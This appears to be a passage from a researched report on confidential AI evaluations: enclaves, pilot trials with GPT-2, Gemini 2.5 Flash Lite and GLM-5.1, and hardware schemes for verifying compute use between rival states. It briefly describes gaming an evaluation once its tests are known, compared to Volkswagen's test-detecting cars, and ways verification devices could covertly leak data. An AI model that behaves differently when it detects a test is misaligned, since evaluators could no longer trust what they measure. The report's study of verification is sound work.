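The evaluator needs something that the owner wants to hide, such as the weights. The owner needs assurance that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits and handling sensitive material properly, and the easiest way to get it is to watch the tests, which the evaluator wants to hide.

Evaluators mostly want to hide their test questions. If the questions end up in a model's training data, a good score may show only that the model has seen them before. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks may also be dangerous in themselves. And a company that knows how an evaluator measures a model can improve the score without improving the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars recognised the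 official emissions test and behaved differently during it.

The same applies to inspections of a company's defences against theft. A company that knows which logs an inspector will search can tidy up those logs and leave the rest.

Evaluators usually send their questions through an interface that the developer runs. The developer may promise not to store the questions, but the evaluator can't check. The creators of ARC-AGI, a test of reasoning, therefore use a "semi-private" set of questions on such interfaces and keep a fully private set off them. Bucknall and colleagues found that most proposals for safer evaluations protect only the developer. This is hard to change because developers have more power than evaluators, though a badly written law could reverse the imbalance and force developers to give access that puts their models at risk.

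One objection is that developers can help evaluators more if they know what the tests are. After an early audit by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic said that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could provide much of this help by giving evaluators more information and access. The evaluators might waste time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but they would stay independent.

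Bucknall and colleagues also consider a neutral third party, similar to the one Coe and Vaynman suggested for arms control. The alternative is to use cryptography or special hardware so that nobody has to see everything.

### Letting a program do the looking

In the technical approach, the two sides agree on a program, run it on private data and release only the result. According to Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, the advantage over human inspectors is that both sides can check beforehand that the program stores and sends nothing else. Trask, Messing and colleagues give the classic example of two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. A program could compare the balances, report who has more and delete everything.

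A security auditor could use the same idea. At Google, for example, an agreed program could have run the search of transfer logs that might have exposed Ding, and reported only the number of suspicious uploads. No trial has done this so far, because all of them tested models rather than companies' defences.

The result can still reveal confidential information. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, but 20 well-chosen questions can distinguish about a million possibilities. An inspector who could keep asking whether the code contained a particular technique might gradually work out the whole recipe. The two sides therefore have to agree on how many questions the inspector may ask, as well as on the program. Output that looks harmless can also reveal secrets. Evaluators like to see the probability a model assigns to each possible next word because this makes their statistics more precise,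 but Bucknall and colleagues note that these probabilities can also reveal a detail of the model's architecture.

### How an enclave works

Running an agreed program solves only part of the problem, because somebody owns the computer it runs on and might look inside. A hardware enclave is meant to prevent this. It is a protected computing environment in which the chip encrypts everything in working memory, so that the operator of the machine cannot read it. In simplified form, an evaluation in an enclave works like this:

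1. The manufacturer builds secret keys into the chip and publishes certificates that let outsiders recognise a genuine one.
2. When the enclave starts, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the software it is running. The chip signs this fingerprint.
3. The developer and the evaluator each compare the fingerprint with that of the software they agreed on. If it differs, they send nothing.
4. If it matches, the developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the test questions, both over encrypted connections.
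5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

The fingerprint proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. Both sides need to know what it does, which is difficult if the developer's code is a trade secret. Trask and colleagues suggest letting each side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only approved operations that cannot send data anywhere. Hidden code could multiply two tables of numbers, for example, but could not open a network connection.

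Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, since nobody else can rebuild its lowest layers of software. Attackers with physical access to the machines have broken enclaves, so Trask and colleagues overgeneralize when they say that a cloud company could not recover readable data even by physically inspecting the memory.

It therefore matters who has custody of the computer, since the developer's weights and the evaluator's questions are each safer in their owner's building. Harack thinks enclaves are probably good enough for checking commercial models, but not for protecting state secrets, because they were not designed to withstand attacks by a great power. This is a serious limitation for frontier AI companies, since the most capable states are among the most likely thieves of their technology.

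### The 2024 trial with stand-ins

In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for working with data without seeing it, tested an enclave with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The test put no real secrets at risk. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, Anthropic used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of its own, and the institute used five rows from a public set of biology questions.

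The enclave ran on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud. A researcher wrote the test using a mock model and mock data. Once both organisations had reviewed and approved the code, the enclave received the actual model and questions, sent the result only to the researcher and shut down. The set-up hid the weights from the institute and the questions from Anthropic, but the researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which alone could reveal a valuable insight if the model came from a frontier company.

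The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the other 96% of the time agreeing on what to run. Twenty-eight minutes is quick for a single test, but an inspection might involve hundreds, and lawyers would probably examine the code for a real model more carefully.

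The trial did not test a large model, a group of chips working together, or methods that look inside a model. Trask and colleagues warn that in a large cluster, the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about the model. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the 2024 trial also fell short of the main goal of having two organisations protect their actual confidential assets.

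Harack was more optimistic in April 2026, when he wrote that the approach "could be applied at scale today". A trial with GPT-2 and five rows of data is not enough to support that claim.

### Google's test with a real model

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial in which outside evaluators tested its model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the test questions. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, used questions it had held in reserve, which no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private questions about harmful content.

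Google's claim needs some qualification. The technical paper, which Google staff wrote together with the other participants, lists several gaps:

- Google could not replace all of its proprietary code in time, so the evaluators could neither inspect everything nor restrict all the hidden parts to approved operations. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders could not rebuild part of the system software exactly, which made its fingerprint harder to check independently.
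- Google's own services signed and verified the report that showed what the enclave was running.

All three gaps weaken the evaluators' protection against Google more than Google's protection against the evaluators. The test also ran on Google's own cloud. There is no sign that Google looked at the questions, but the evaluators still had to trust it to some extent, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

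The trial is encouraging about the protection of Google's own secrets, but it was not a very demanding test. The weights stayed on Google's cloud, and the evaluators had no physical access to the machines and no known wish to steal anything. The published accounts of the 2024 and 2026 trials describe no attempt to break in. AVERI's test used a single H100, whereas the largest models need many chips. Trask, Messing and colleagues name secure clusters as their next step.

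Another trial used a much larger model and let the auditor record its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it works. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes how Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave with eight chips. Recording activations was about a third slower with the enclave than without it, while ordinary use was 5% to 7% slower. Most of the difference arose because the auditing tool forced the computer to send instructions to the chips one at a time over an encrypted link.

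Tinfoil has a commercial interest in these figures, because McCann-Sayles and Verma wrote for the company and Pour Demain used its enclave service. The figures also measure speed, not resistance to theft. Unlimited exports of activations might help a rival reconstruct the model, so Pour Demain's design restricts and monitors what the auditor takes out. This again raises the problem of deciding how much is safe to export.

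### Checking computing use between rival states

Rival states have a harder problem, because neither can trust chips made in the other's country or by its allies. Baker and colleagues consider the technical ways of verifying an AI agreement too easy to circumvent for now, but they describe two kinds of device that could be attached to existing chips. A network tap would copy the data passing between chips for inspectors to compare with the work the company had declared. Sensors such as power meters would show roughly how much computing the chips had done in total. If the declared work explained only 70% of the electricity the chips had used, the company would have to account for the rest.

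Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every obstacle they identified, but they also list much unfinished work, including suitable taps, tamper-proof enclosures for servers, and small computing clusters that both states can guard. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these, so some authors would rather rely on human inspectors for now.

Harack's solution is a neutral data centre that both states oversee. A company's computers would produce hashes of their work as they ran. Later, the company would bring the data to the centre, which would use the hashes to check whether the data was original. An agreed program would then check the data against the rules. Harack expects a fuller system of this kind to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. The centre would also be an extremely attractive target for spies, because it would handle secrets from both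 countries.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, would keep the data at the company's own site. His working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, does not rely on enclaves or on any chip that both states have to trust:

1. Taps read the traffic entering and leaving the AI servers and send the inspecting state only hashes of it. The company keeps the traffic itself.
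2. The inspecting state later picks some of the hashes at random. The company has to feed the matching data into a sealed set of computers at its site.
3. Each state has its own computers there. Both repeat the work, check it against the rules and release a verdict only if they agree.
4. The company gets a copy of everything that goes out and recomputes it, to make sure that the inspectors' devices have not added a hidden message.

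A hash protects a one-page insight better than a limit on volume does, because it has only one correct value. If a device were rigged to hide part of a training method in the hash, the hash would be wrong and the company would notice. The taps don't send the time, because its last digits could carry a message. A device could still be rigged to leak one bit by failing, so Cankaya would limit how many failures the two sides tolerate.

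Random checks can catch a persistent cheat without examining much data. Suppose that inspectors check one in every 1,000 jobs and that a state secretly runs 5,000 forbidden ones. The chance that they pick at least one of these is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

For a single forbidden job, it is only 0.1%. Both figures depend on the inspectors' software recognising any forbidden job it checks, which may be the hardest part.

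Cankaya aims for a system that states could install within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. These figures are goals and do not come from tests. He asks experts to point out errors in the draft, and expects critics to improve the design on paper before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory.

Even a finished version would need people to guard the site, check the wiring and take suspicious parts away for examination. These inspectors would see cables and server racks instead of training code, so they would have much less confidential information to remember than inspectors of a whole lab. But the taps would record only what passed through the monitored servers. If a state had agreed to stop certain research, the taps would not show whether its scientists were still working on it at a whiteboard.
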